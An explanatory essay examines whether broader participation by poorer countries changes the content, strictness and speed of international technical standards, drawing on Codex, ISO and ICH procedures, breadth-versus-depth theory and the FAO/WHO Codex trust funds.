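# Does broader participation change the substance of international technical safety standards?

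## International standards bodies and what it means to take part in them

A technical standard is a published rule or guideline on how to make, test, measure or manage something. For example, a standard may set how much of a heavy metal a food may contain, how a drug company should test whether its tablets remain stable in storage, or what a firm must do before it can describe its environmental management as sound. International bodies write standards through committees of national delegates and experts. In 2024 the main bodies issued more than 7,000 new or revised standards, according to *International Standards Development Organizations*, a chapter of the World Bank's World Development Report 2025. Rich countries have done most of the writing. Many governments, development agencies and standards bodies now want low- and middle-income countries to do more of it, and expect the rules to suit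 those countries better as a result. Whether wider participation changes what standards require, how demanding they are and how long they take to develop is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between bodies.

### How a voluntary text comes to bind

An international standard does not become binding just because a committee adopts it. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations food standards body, describes its texts as voluntary on its page *About Codex texts*, saying that a government must write a text into national law before anyone can enforce it. Governments often do this, and once national legislation refers to a voluntary standard, the standard becomes what trade lawyers call a technical regulation and compliance becomes mandatory.

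Two trade agreements that came into force with the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995 push governments to use international standards. The Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS) covers food safety and animal and plant health. It names Codex as the reference for food safety and presumes that national rules that conform to Codex standards are lawful. A government that wants a stricter rule needs a scientific justification. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) covers most other product rules. It requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose.

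The WTO's TBT Agreement does not name approved standards bodies. Instead, a WTO committee laid down six principles for recognising an international standard, including openness and a "development dimension". ISO/IEC (2026) reprint all six at the front of their joint rulebook. In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body upheld Peru's complaint against a European regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for one species, although a Codex standard let sellers use the name, with a qualifier, for Peruvian fish. The judges added that a Codex text can count as an international standard even if it was not adopted by consensus. In 2012 the Appellate Body declined to treat a "dolphin-safe" definition from a regional agreement on tuna fishing as an international standard, because new countries could join that agreement only by invitation. Openness therefore has some legal weight, whether or not it changes the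 text of a standard.

Finally, contracts can impose standards. A supermarket or clothing chain can demand a certificate from its suppliers even where no law requires one. The World Bank Group's *Who Writes the Rules?* gives the examples of a Kenyan coffee exporter and a Bangladeshi garment maker who work to specifications that they almost certainly had no part in drafting. Non-tariff measures, such as pesticide specifications and labelling requirements, now affect 90 per cent of world trade, up from 15 per cent in the late 1990s, according to the World Bank's *International standards proliferate reshaping global economy* (2025).

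### Codex: eight steps and three decisions

Any member state of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) or of the World Health Organization (WHO) can join the Codex Alimentarius Commission by notifying either agency. Codex is therefore an open body, unlike a club body, which limits membership to a few. Each member has one vote, but the European Union, a member in its own right, can cast as many votes as it has member states present. Specialised committees prepare the texts, and a host government chairs each committee and pays its running costs. FAO and WHO convene panels of scientists to advise on safe levels. FAO and WHO's *Codex Alimentarius Commission Procedural Manual* (2023) requires the Commission to make every effort to reach consensus, meaning agreement without sustained objection. The Commission may vote only if that fails, and a simple majority of the votes cast decides.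 The ordinary budget does not cover travel costs for national delegations.

A standard normally goes through eight steps:

1. The Commission decides to start the work, after its Executive Committee has reviewed the proposal, and picks a committee to do it.
2. The Secretariat arranges a proposed draft. For residues of pesticides and veterinary drugs, it circulates the limits that the scientific panels recommend.
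3. Members and interested international organisations send written comments, including on what the draft would mean for their economic interests.
4. The committee considers the comments and may amend the text.
5. The Commission decides whether to adopt the text as a "draft standard".
6. Members and organisations comment a second time.
7. The committee considers those comments and may amend the text again.
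8. The Commission decides whether to adopt the text as a Codex standard.

The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Procedural Manual 31st Edition* lists later revisions to the definitions in this procedure, but the eight steps remain.

The full membership of the Codex Alimentarius Commission decides at Steps 1, 5 and 8 of the procedure for setting a standard. Most of the rewriting happens between those points, in committee, at Steps 4 and 7. A country that stays away from the committee can still object in the Commission, but by then the other delegations may have spent years on a compromise and be reluctant to reopen it. If the committee recommends it and the Commission agrees by two-thirds of the votes cast, the text skips Steps 6 and 7, including the second round of comments. The Commission can also send a draft back to an earlier step or hold it at Step 8. FAO and WHO expect a standard to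 take no more than five years under normal circumstances.

Two Codex rules matter for tracing influence. The quorum for adopting a standard is low, requiring only a majority of the members attending the session, provided that this majority includes at least 25 countries and a fifth of the whole membership. A member that still disagrees when the others adopt a text can have its disagreement recorded as a reservation, which is often the clearest evidence of which members did not get the outcome they wanted.

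### ISO: national committees and two kinds of member

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies, one per country, such as Germany's DIN or the Kenya Bureau of Standards. Some are government agencies and others are private associations. ISO has 130 full members, 39 correspondent members and 4 subscribers, and only full members have a say in how it is run. Its counterpart for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), works in much the same way, and the two share some committees, including the one on artificial intelligence.

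A national body chooses its level of involvement in each committee. Participating members must vote on every formal ballot and contribute to meetings. Observing members receive the documents and may comment and attend meetings, but do not vote on the committee's own business. However, every national body, whatever its status in the committee, may vote on the enquiry draft (the first version sent to all members for a ballot) and the final draft. Under ISO's voting rule, a draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

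Working groups draft the standards. Participating members appoint the experts, who act in a personal capacity rather than for their country. A committee can start a new project only if two-thirds of the participating members voting approve it and at least five of them, or four in a small committee, provide experts. Experts from five countries are therefore enough to write a standard that may be used worldwide. A project lapses automatically if it has not reached its final ballot within 36 months, unless the committee obtains a single extension of up to a year. These limits took effect on 5 October 2026, as ISO (2026) had announced in May, along with a rule that every project must sit in a working group and encouragement to look abroad for committee chairs.

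Before each national vote, a national "mirror committee" should gather the views of domestic firms, regulators, academics and consumers and turn them into one position. Mirror committees differ greatly in strength, and the make-up of delegations hints at this. In high-income countries, 57 per cent of delegates are company representatives and 13 per cent are staff of the standards body. In low-income countries, 49 per cent are staff of the standards body. An official who covers several committees and has few firms at home to consult has the same vote as a delegation of industry engineers, but can probably contribute much less to the discussion of a test method.

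### ICH: a club that opened

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes guidelines on how companies test and manufacture medicines. Drug regulators and industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan founded it in 1990 and did not open full membership to the rest of the world until 2015. A regulator that wants to join must already have attended meetings, sent experts to working groups and implemented a core set of ICH guidelines. New members have therefore already adopted the basic texts they might have wanted to change. Experts from regulators and industry draft each guideline, and regulators consult the public in their own jurisdictions. The regulatory members then adopt the final version and add it to their own requirements.

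### The participation gap

In 2025 the World Bank and ISO asked 116 national standards bodies how many ISO and IEC committees they had taken part in during the previous year. The average was 228 for high-income countries and 20 for low-income ones. These averages are widely cited, but usually without the medians, which show a somewhat different pattern.

| Income group | Committees, mean | Committees, median | Delegates sent to plenary meetings, mean | Delegates, median |
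|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Lower-middle | 41 | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Upper-middle | 125 | 48 | 65 | 5 |
| High | 228 | 70 | 525 | 58 |

A few very active countries pull the high-income mean far above the median. Comparing medians narrows the gap between high-income and upper-middle-income countries to 70 committees against 48. It widens the gap between high-income and low-income countries, whose ratio is more than twenty to one by the median and eleven to one by the mean. The median low-income country sent one delegate to plenary meetings in all of 2024. Only 13 of ISO's 24 low-income members answered the survey, so these figures rest on a small group.

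The World Bank also converts the means into shares, putting high-income countries on 84 per cent of ISO's active technical committees and low-income ones on 7 per cent. These shares match the means divided by ISO's 270 technical committees, but they cannot be right. If half the high-income countries sat on 70 committees or fewer and none sat on more than 270, their mean could not exceed about 170. The high-income mean of 228 must therefore include subcommittees, of which ISO has another 509. The gap between the income groups is real, but the percentages overstate the share of ISO's committees that the average high-income country sits on.

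The World Bank Group argues that developing countries are "takers" of standards and seldom "shapers", and that standards sometimes suit local conditions poorly as a result. ISO's *World Development Report 2025 Roundtable* adds higher compliance costs and unintended barriers as further effects. ISO also says that developing countries make up more than three-quarters of its members and that their engagement "ensures" that standards reflect their needs. Both organizations infer the quality of standards from the number of participants, without examining the text of any standard.

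The number of committees a country joins doesn't show how much it influences the content of standards, partly because of ISO's own rules. A participating member loses its status if it misses two committee meetings in a row and has no expert in the technical work, or if it fails to vote. An abstention counts as taking part. A national body could therefore attend every other meeting by video, abstain on every ballot, and still count as a participating member. Countries also join committees for reasons other than changing the text. Among standards bodies in low-income countries, 69 per cent named cooperation with other countries as a main benefit of taking part, and 46 per cent named early knowledge of standards that they might adopt at home. Influence over content mattered to 62 per cent, compared with 83 per cent in high-income countries.

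Some committees also matter more to a given country than others. Low-income countries make up 13 per cent of the membership of ISO's food and agriculture committees but 1.4 per cent in information technology. A country that sits on three committees may have picked the three that matter to its exporters. This complicates the most suggestive finding in the World Bank's data, that countries are more likely to adopt standards they helped to develop, and that those standards are more likely to be among their five best sellers. Participation may have made the text fit the country's needs, but it seems at least as likely that the country joined because its firms already needed the standard. The same survey found that as a country's income rises, requests from industry increasingly decide which committees it joins.

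Broader participation might also matter less than how standards are written. CEN-CENELEC's *The World Bank dedicates flagship publication to standards* (2026), an interview about the report, proposes writing graduated levels into international standards, as the EU did with vehicle emissions from Euro 1 to Euro 7. It argues that this would do at least as much to level the playing field as bringing in more participants. The World Bank similarly advises the poorest countries to first adapt international standards to what local firms can manage, then align with them, and author standards as they grow wealthier. Neither proposal strictly needs new participants, though drafters from rich countries might not often think of graduated levels unprompted.

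### From membership to a changed text

Much of the confusion goes away if one treats participation as a ladder and asks how far up a country has climbed.

| Rung | What the country does | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Notifies Codex, pays ISO's fee, meets ICH's entry conditions | Membership lists |
| Attendance | Sends a delegate or joins by video | Lists of participants |
| Written comments | Responds to a draft, for instance at Codex Steps 3 and 6 | Comment files |
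| Leading a working group | Supplies the chair, convenor or main drafter | Group reports, successive drafts |
| Changed text | Gets a word, a number or a category into the adopted standard | Comparison of the final text with an alternative |

A country can take part in some ways without taking part in others. A government can comment on a draft without sending anyone to a meeting. The Codex Alimentarius Commission also runs electronic working groups between sessions, which it presents as a way for members whose representatives may not attend to contribute to a particular piece of work. Leading a group gives a country less freedom to promote its own position than it may seem to. ISO requires convenors and committee chairs to set aside their national position, and a convenor who pushed the home country's position too openly would have trouble getting consensus. But the leader does get to write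 the first draft and set the agenda, so other delegates have to argue for changes to existing text.

Some influence bypasses the ladder. Codex sets a maximum residue limit, the highest pesticide residue it allows in a food, partly from field trials that follow the highest use any country has authorised. If farmers in a hot, pest-ridden region need heavier spraying, and their government submits trials that show it, the recommended limit can rise before any delegate has spoken. A country that cannot afford trials has little evidence to contribute on the limit, however many meetings it attends. Participants can also exert influence by opposing a proposal until its backers withdraw it, which leaves very little written record.

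Only the top rung counts as influence in the strict sense, meaning a change in the adopted text that would not have happened without the participant. Such a change can affect a standard's content, its strictness or the time it takes to adopt. Content is the standard's scope, definitions, categories and test conditions. Strictness is how demanding the standard is to meet, so a lower limit on a contaminant makes it stricter. Time is measured from the decision to start until adoption, and the World Bank finds that each additional country on an ISO committee is associated with a small delay of about three days.

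The content of a standard can change a good deal while its strictness changes little. A committee might add a separate category, with a looser limit, for a food that poor countries export, and leave every other limit alone. Coverage can matter more than how strict any one limit is. Governments around the world have set residue limits on rice for 1,144 pesticides, and Codex has done so for 66. For the other pesticides, an exporter has no international limit to point to and has to meet whatever the importing country demands.

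### The missing comparison

A member's influence on a standard is the difference between that standard and what it would have been without the member, which nobody can observe directly. The influence of new members is especially hard to isolate because membership grew while nearly everything else about standards was changing. ISO gained a wave of low- and middle-income members in 1993, as the trade negotiations that created the WTO drew to a close. Those negotiations brought countries in, but they also gave standards new legal force, which raised the stakes for existing members. Over the following decades, supply chains lengthened, laboratories learned to detect ever smaller traces of contaminants, and ISO's stock of standards grew from 11,461 in 2000 to almost 21,000. Attributing the differences between an ISO standard from 1985 and one from 2015 to new members would therefore credit them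 with the effects of all these changes.

A claim of influence therefore requires comparing the adopted text with something else. An earlier draft of the same standard is the closest match, because the body, the subject and most of the science stay the same, and written comments show who asked for the change. But several countries may have wanted the same change, new data may have arrived between drafts, and a first draft may already contain concessions to objections the drafters expected.

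A national rule, such as an EU or United States limit on the same substance, shows what a powerful member chose when it did not have to persuade other countries. It is an imperfect benchmark because that member answers to its own farmers, companies and voters, and would have departed from the international standard on some points even if no poor country had joined the committee.

Comparing a standards body before and after it opened to broader participation fits the question best, but this comparison is also the most exposed to other changes over the same period. It works better when the body opened suddenly and kept its subject and procedures, and hardly works when members joined gradually over decades. A claim of influence becomes fairly credible if two of these comparisons point the same way, but attendance figures alone provide no comparison.

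## Why more members could loosen a standard, tighten it or leave it unchanged

Political scientists have long argued about whether an international agreement must weaken as it takes in more members. They call the range of members an agreement's breadth, and how much it demands of them its depth. For a technical standard, depth is roughly strictness. The common view is that breadth reduces depth, because the governments that care least about a problem will sign only a mild agreement, so a group that wants them to join must demand less. Most of this work concerns treaties, and it applies only partly to standards.

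### Starting small

The best-known version of the argument comes from *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998). *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) illustrates it with eleven countries that pollute the same sea. Each country has a preferred level of pollution, and they vote on a single level for everyone. Under majority rule, the median country's preferred level wins, because a majority would oppose any move away from it. The median country is the one in the middle when the members are ranked from cleanest to dirtiest. If all eleven join, the median is country 6. If only the five cleanest join, it is country 3, and the rule is much stricter.

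Downs, Rocke and Barsoom conclude that a body that starts small will tend to reach deeper cooperation than one that starts large, and that the committed countries should write the rules first and admit others as they become willing to accept them. The order matters partly because the paper's model requires a two-thirds vote, which makes it harder for later members to loosen an existing rule. The medicines council ICH, which has entry conditions, comes close to this design, while Codex, an open body, is nearly the opposite.

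Gilligan points out that, in the eleven-country example, leaving out the dirtier countries makes the rule stricter but gives up whatever those countries would have done under a milder one. Gilligan also notes that countries 1 and 2 could pollute more than they do now and still comply.

### Letting members accept different levels

Gilligan mainly objects to the assumption that every country must accept the same level. If two countries are willing to pollute very little, he sees no reason they would have to pollute more to bring in a third. The third country wants to keep its own pollution high and gains nothing from dirtier neighbours. The three can sign an agreement with strict limits for two members and a looser limit for the third that is still below its current pollution.

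In his formal model, a randomly chosen country invites others to join an agreement and proposes a pollution level for each of them. If any invited country refuses, a proposer is again chosen at random. Once all accept, if a member cheats, the others go back to polluting as they like for a period. One numerical case has five countries, the fifth of which would like to pollute twice as much as the others.

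| | Proposer | Each of countries 2 to 4 | Country 5 | Total pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Agreement without country 5 | 0.465 | 0.333 | 2 | 3.465 |
| Agreement with all five | 0.514 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.182 |

In the model, bringing in country 5, the least willing country, makes countries 2 to 4 cut their pollution more. They benefit when country 5 pollutes less, so the proposer can ask more of them and they will still sign. This result depends on the generous assumption that country 5's refusal would stop the whole deal. Country 5 signs only for that reason, because it would be better off staying out if the others still made their cuts.

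Gilligan still expects the trade-off where members must share one policy, as with the European Union's single currency, and some agreements exist specifically to get everyone to adopt one policy. Technical standards often resemble these cases, because a committee normally publishes one text for all. How far his argument against the trade-off applies to standards therefore depends on how much variation one text allows. A food standard can set different limits for different products, and a management standard can let each firm choose its own targets. A standard for the dimensions of a connector allows much less variation.

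Differences among states also make agreements harder to design. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, argue that offering every state the same agreement ignores their different compliance costs, while tailoring an agreement to each state multiplies negotiating costs. The effect of adding members may also depend on timing. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups face a trade-off between the number of members and the depth of commitments when they write their first trade agreement, but expect no such trade-off in follow-up agreements. If the same is true of standards, new members should dilute a first standard on a subject more than a revision of an existing one.

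### Evidence from environmental treaties

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested the trade-off on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols, all open to every country. They counted how many countries had ratified each one by 2006 and adjusted for how long it had been open. They also recorded whether each text had features such as numerical targets, monitoring or enforcement, using yes-or-no coding because finer scales had proved unreliable.

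Treaties with specific numerical targets attracted 30 per cent fewer ratifications, consistent with the trade-off. Monitoring and enforcement provisions made no significant difference, although Bernauer and colleagues concede that many of them may be too weak to deter governments from joining. Provisions for settling disputes were associated with 29 per cent more ratifications, and technical or financial help for all members with 79 per cent more. Help aimed at developing countries was associated with 648 per cent more, an effect so large that it probably also reflects which treaties include such help. Bernauer and colleagues concluded that governments do not necessarily have to weaken a treaty to get more countries to join.

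This finding is less reassuring for standards than it sounds. The study measures how a finished text affects the number of countries that join, whereas the question here is how the participating countries affect the text. Bernauer and colleagues say that a trade-off may well exist at the bargaining stage, where negotiators may already have settled on something mild enough for most countries. Numerical targets did go with fewer ratifications, and they are the treaty feature that most resembles a limit in a food standard. The study records only whether a treaty has such targets, so it cannot distinguish demanding targets from trivial ones.

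### An invented example: one limit, seven countries

In an invented example, a committee of three countries has to set a limit for a contaminant in a food. The members prefer limits of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.30 milligrams per kilogram. Four more countries then join, and the table shows three possible groups of newcomers.

| Members | Preferred limits, strictest first | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Club of three | 0.10, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.10 |
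| Club plus newcomers at 0.05, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.80 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.30, 0.30, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Club plus newcomers at 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Club plus four newcomers at 0.05 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.05 |

If the committee votes and the median preference wins, the same increase in membership can triple the limit, leave it unchanged or halve it, depending on what the newcomers want. Poorer countries won't necessarily want looser limits. A country that exports food grown in contaminated soil probably wants a looser limit, but one that imports that food and has few laboratories to check shipments may want a strict one.

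Consensus changes the outcome because a committee must satisfy both its strictest and its most lenient members. Suppose each country rejects any limit stricter than the one it prefers, because its own producers would fail it, but accepts a looser limit up to three times its preference. The original club can then agree only on 0.30, which is three times its median. If the first group of newcomers joins, no limit is acceptable to everyone, because the strictest country accepts nothing above 0.15 and the most lenient nothing below 0.80. The second group also causes deadlock, even though it leaves the median unchanged. Its two strictest members accept nothing above 0.15, and two other countries accept nothing below 0.30.

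A committee in that position has three likely options. The strict countries can accept a loose limit, 0.80 with the first group or 0.30 with the second, and record reservations. The committee can split the food into categories, with a low limit for most products and a higher one for a type that only some members produce. Or it can publish nothing. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) gives electrical plugs as a case where no single answer suits everyone. Plugs still differ between countries, and no design fits more than a few countries' sockets without a loss of safety.

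Codex is between the two models, since it seeks consensus but can fall back on a majority vote. If delegates expect a vote, a country far from the median has less reason to hold out, so the outcome should move towards the median even when no vote is held.

### Early information and a single voice

The example gives every country's preference equal weight. Büthe and Mattli (2011) argue in "The Rise of Private Regulation in the World Economy", the opening chapter of *The New Global Rulers*, that influence in private standards bodies goes to countries whose domestic institutions provide information early and present a single national position, whatever the size of their economies.

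In ISO and the IEC, a committee decides a standard's scope and basic principles early and fills in details later. It reopens a settled point only if members reject the whole draft. An objection counts only if it comes with a technical reason, and committees have overruled objections that lacked one. Because each country has one national position, other delegates feel some obligation to accommodate it, but less when people from that country contradict each other.

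In 2001 and 2002 Büthe and Mattli surveyed firms in five industries in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain and received 1,385 replies. When firms explained why they had managed to influence a standard, 73 per cent of those in the United States and 79 per cent in Europe rated involvement, and early involvement, as important or very important. European firms heard about new work sooner. By the public enquiry, the last point at which firms can affect the technical content, 83 per cent of European firms knew about a forthcoming standard, against fewer than 70 per cent of American ones. Büthe and Mattli attribute the gap to the fact that most European countries have a single national standards body, while the United States has hundreds of competing ones that treat news from ISO as something to sell to members.

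The pattern reverses in accounting, where American institutions are the coordinated ones and American interests tend to prevail, according to Büthe and Mattli's summary of their book, *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011). This is fairly strong evidence that national wealth alone does not explain the result. But all five surveyed countries are rich, and the survey recorded firms' impressions of their own influence without comparing drafts. Büthe and Mattli only infer what happens in poorer countries. They expect a lack of travel money and technical expertise to hold those countries back before the quality of domestic coordination matters. If they are right, a newcomer needs a working mirror committee at home at least as much as a seat on the international committee.

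### Why the text may not move at all

A newcomer may want what the existing members want, like the middle group in the example. It can also want something different and get none of it, for at least three reasons.

A new member may lack the data to support its objection. If a delegate says that a limit of 0.10 would shut her country's farmers out of the market, the committee will ask how much of the crop exceeds 0.10, in which regions and by which test method. Without survey results, the committee can sympathise and still leave the limit unchanged.

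A country that joins at the comment stage can propose a different numerical limit for a product, but by then the committee has usually decided which products and hazards the standard covers. If the country's main objection is that the standard addresses the wrong problem, the comment form has no good place to raise it.

Expert advice may also determine a limit in practice. Codex, for example, starts from its scientific panels' pesticide limits, and a delegation that wants a different figure has to challenge the evidence. This could make a standard harder to loosen or tighten, for powerful existing members as well as new ones.

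These explanations leave different evidence in the files. If members lacked data, the files contain objections without figures. If the agenda was closed, they contain comments that the committee ruled out of scope. If experts controlled the limit, it matches the panel's recommendation in every draft.

### Strictness multiplied by uptake

A looser standard can prevent more harm than a strict one if enough additional countries adopt it. In another invented example, ten countries each have 1,000 illnesses a year from a contaminant. A strict limit prevents 80 per cent of the illnesses where it applies, but only three countries adopt it, so it prevents 2,400 a year. A looser limit prevents 50 per cent, but eight countries adopt it, so it prevents 4,000. With three countries adopting the strict limit, the looser one prevents more illnesses if at least five countries adopt it.

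The total depends on whether the three strict countries keep their own limit. If they do, while the other five adopt the looser one, the total rises to 4,900. If they switch to the looser limit, 900 more people a year fall ill in those countries, even though the world as a whole gains. The WTO requires governments to justify rules stricter than Codex's scientifically, which pushes them towards switching.

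The benefit of wider adoption also depends on enforcement. If the five new adopters enforce the limit so poorly that it prevents only an eighth of their illnesses, and the first three have switched to it, the total prevented falls to 2,125, fewer than the strict limit prevented alone. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (2021), a study of the world trade system, makes the same distinction between depth on paper, found in the agreement's text, and depth in practice, estimated from what members do.

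Theory gives the looser option some support. In the model in *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* (2022), loose agreements attract more countries than tight ones but do not last as long. They still leave some countries better off and none worse off. In Gilligan's five-country example, total pollution is lower when the reluctant country joins on easy terms. The treaty evidence allows a rough estimate of how much a stricter treaty must achieve to make up for lost members. If numerical targets reduce a treaty's membership by 30 per cent, it must achieve about 43 per cent more in each remaining country to have the same total effect, assuming that all members matter equally.

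### What each account predicts

| Account | Expected effect of new members | What would support it in a case |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth costs depth | The limit moves towards what the newcomers prefer, usually looser; bodies that opened late keep their strict early texts | The adopted limit is looser than the club's earlier draft or rule, with no new evidence to explain it |
| Members can accept different levels | Existing limits stay, and the text gains categories, tiers or exemptions | New categories that newcomers asked for |
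| Consensus gives weight to the extremes | A loose limit with reservations, a split into categories, or no standard | Long deadlock, then a compromise far from the median or an abandoned draft |
| Early information and a single voice | Change only where a newcomer arrived early with data and an agreed position | Successful proposals in early drafts, rejected ones in late comments |
| Expert advice fixes the number | None, unless new data reaches the panel | The limit follows the panel's advice whoever attends |
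| Strictness times uptake | Possibly a looser text, but more countries applying it | National adoption and enforcement rise after the body opens |

Some outcomes have more than one possible explanation. If a limit rises after exporting countries join, they may have outvoted the strict members, or they may have brought measurements that changed the experts' minds. The order of events can usually distinguish the two, because measurements that changed the experts' minds should predate the new limit.

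## Paying for delegates from poorer countries to attend food standards meetings

Codex has come closest to a deliberate test of broader participation. From 2004 to 2015 its parent agencies, FAO and WHO, ran a trust fund that paid for officials from poorer countries to attend Codex meetings. In 2016 they replaced it with a second fund that paid mainly for work in those countries, such as training officials and collecting data. Neither fund was an experiment. Governments had to meet eligibility criteria, so the countries that received money already differed from the others. The criteria were meant to balance the sometimes conflicting wishes of donors and recipients, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *FAO/WHO Trust Fund for Participation of Developing Countries in Codex Standard-Setting Procedures*.

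### Why the first fund paid for travel

The case for travel money rested largely on a review that FAO and WHO commissioned. Traill, Bedouin and colleagues (2002) visited 24 countries for *Evaluation of the Codex Alimentarius and Other FAO and WHO Food Standards* and received questionnaires from 103 of the 186 governments they contacted. Developing countries named lack of money as by far the main barrier to fuller participation in Codex. They gave little weight to a shortage of qualified staff, senior officials' lack of time, or problems with languages and visas.

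Of the low-income countries that replied, 86 per cent rated Codex standards very important for protecting their own consumers, compared with 42 per cent of high-income countries. Many poorer countries cannot afford to write a full set of food rules, so they borrow from Codex.

The answers about money should be discounted somewhat, because governments have a reason to cite a lack of funds when the agencies asking could provide them. Traill and colleagues were only partly persuaded that money was the problem, since they observed that low-income governments did not always rank Codex meetings high among competing demands on their budgets. They supported the proposed trust fund but thought building national capacity was possibly more important.

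The fund began by paying for travel. When it launched, Fruitnet reported that it would run for twelve years and help 120 developing countries send officials to meetings, and that the first contribution came from Switzerland.

### Who came, and what they could do there

The first fund supported 2,359 participants in Codex meetings and trained more than 1,100 people, according to Codex Alimentarius' *FAO/WHO Codex Trust Fund*. That averages fewer than two trips per country per year across 120 countries and twelve years, while Codex has more than a dozen committees. Codex's membership grew from 169 to 188 over the same period. The fund may have encouraged a few governments to join, but WTO law had already given them a strong reason to.

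By about 2010, attendance was no longer the most obvious problem. Slorach, Kedera and two other consultants reviewed participation for FAO around then, after visits to ten countries in Africa and Latin America. Their report was *Options for enhancing developing country participation in Codex and IPPC activities* (the IPPC is the international convention on plant health). They found that developing countries far outnumbered rich ones at meetings of the decision-making bodies but played a much smaller role in what they called decision shaping. Rich countries supplied most of the scientific information behind the standards and most of the experts who assessed it.

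This difference matters more in Codex than it would in a body that always voted, because Codex treats silence as acceptance when it seeks consensus. A delegate who attends but says nothing adds to the consensus without affecting the text. If the Commission votes, the same delegate's presence matters because absent members cannot vote.

Poorer delegations faced many obstacles besides the cost of travel. Slorach and colleagues listed these among others:

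- Several ministries share responsibility for food safety and do not coordinate with each other.
- The country has no laboratory that can produce data to support its position.
- The national Codex committee, which should consult firms and consumers, works badly or does not exist.
- Documents arrive too late for officials who work in a language other than English to agree on comments.
- Trained staff move to other jobs, and a different person attends each meeting.

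Governments still gave lack of money as one of their main reasons for not attending. The consultants replied that at least ten sources of funding existed, although some could not be used for travel. Governments had played down staffing and expertise as obstacles in 2002, but these problems were prominent eight years later, when some of the travel was paid for. A consultants' list and a survey are not strictly comparable, but the change is what one would expect if the cost of travel had been hiding the other obstacles.

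Developing countries also varied widely. Some of the larger food exporters were already proposing new work and backing their positions with data, because an unnecessarily strict standard would reduce their sales. The countries that most needed help with travel tended to be the least able to make use of it.

### Comments and data

Written comments were a poor substitute for sending a delegate, at least in 2002, though they cost less. Government and industry officials in many countries complained to Traill and colleagues that committees ignored comments that had taken a lot of time to prepare. The evaluators concluded that a comment generally received little attention if nobody at the meeting argued for it. Officials made the same complaint to FAO's consultants around 2010.

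Critics of paying for travel understate how strong the case for it was. A country needs both a comment worth defending and a delegate to defend it, so paying for only one probably wastes much of the money.

The 2002 evaluators also proposed solutions that required no travel. Independent facilitators would consult members between sessions and redraft the text to take account of every written comment, and electronic working groups would replace physical ones. Electronic groups have since become a normal part of Codex work.

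Data sent to the scientific panels does not need a delegate to argue for it at the meeting, but few poor countries could run the residue trials used to set pesticide limits. Between 2013 and 2017 the Standards and Trade Development Facility, a separate fund, supported three projects to train people in 17 countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America to produce residue data of the quality regulators accept. Slorach and Spear (2019), who evaluated the projects, describe them as a major exercise in collaboration. This kind of help addresses the problem earlier than a delegate can, but only for standards that depend on measurements.

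### From travel to national capacity

In 2005, a year after the first fund began work, some members were already asking for it to do more than pay for participation, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *FAO/WHO Project and Trust Fund for Enhanced Participation in Codex*. Between June 2014 and February 2015, near the fund's end, evaluators reviewed how it had worked and what it had achieved. According to WHO (2025), the review was meant to inform discussion of what further help developing countries might need. Later in 2015, Codex members agreed on a successor (WHO, *Codex Trust Fund-2*, 2015).

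The second fund explicitly moved from widening participation to building national capacity. Several things favored this change. Attendance at the main meetings had grown, the remaining obstacles were mostly at home, and a working national committee can prepare positions for years, while paying for a delegate's travel has little effect after the meeting. Countries, or groups of countries, applied once a year, and successful applicants received support for up to three years, according to WHO's report on 2020. Codex Alimentarius estimated that helping every eligible country at least once over twelve years would cost $3.3 million a year, more than the entire core budget of Codex in 2002, which was about $2.5 million a year.

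The fund started 43 projects involving 62 countries. According to Codex Alimentarius' *Codex Trust Fund*, these led low- and middle-income countries to propose more new work, present more national positions and submit more data. These are better measures than attendance because they are closer to the text of a standard. But the account gives no figures for them, and the published country stories, such as those from the Maldives and Burkina Faso, are meant to show successes. The results listed for the first fund are numbers of people who travelled or trained. Neither account identifies a standard whose text would have been different without the fund.

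### Nutrition labels on the front of the pack

The negotiation of one Codex text, its guidelines on front-of-pack nutrition labels, can be examined more closely. These labels summarise how healthy a food is. Some are ratings, such as the Nutri-Score letters used in parts of Europe, and others are warnings, such as Chile's black octagons on foods high in sugar or salt.

Poorer countries helped put the subject on the agenda. In 2016 Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic and Uruguay submitted a discussion paper to the food labelling committee. Costa Rica and New Zealand then proposed that Codex provide guidance, and later chaired the electronic working group that drafted it. WHO and consumer groups also contributed. WHO had held a technical meeting on nutrition labelling in 2015, and an association of consumer groups proposed a global standard at the same committee session.

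In *Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health*, Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) counted who attended the committee's five sessions between 2016 and 2023, using the lists in its meeting reports. They sorted countries by income and delegates by employer, and analysed the arguments each side made in 60 documents.

| Countries at an average session | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
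| High-income | 29 | 47.9% |
| Upper-middle-income | 18.4 | 30.4% |
| Lower-middle-income | 10.2 | 16.8% |
| Low-income | 3 | 4.9% |

Low-income countries made up 14 per cent of the world's countries in 2016, but they attended at about a third of the rate that share would suggest. The first fund had closed by then. The study has no figures from the years when the fund was paying for delegates, so it cannot show whether attendance fell after it closed.

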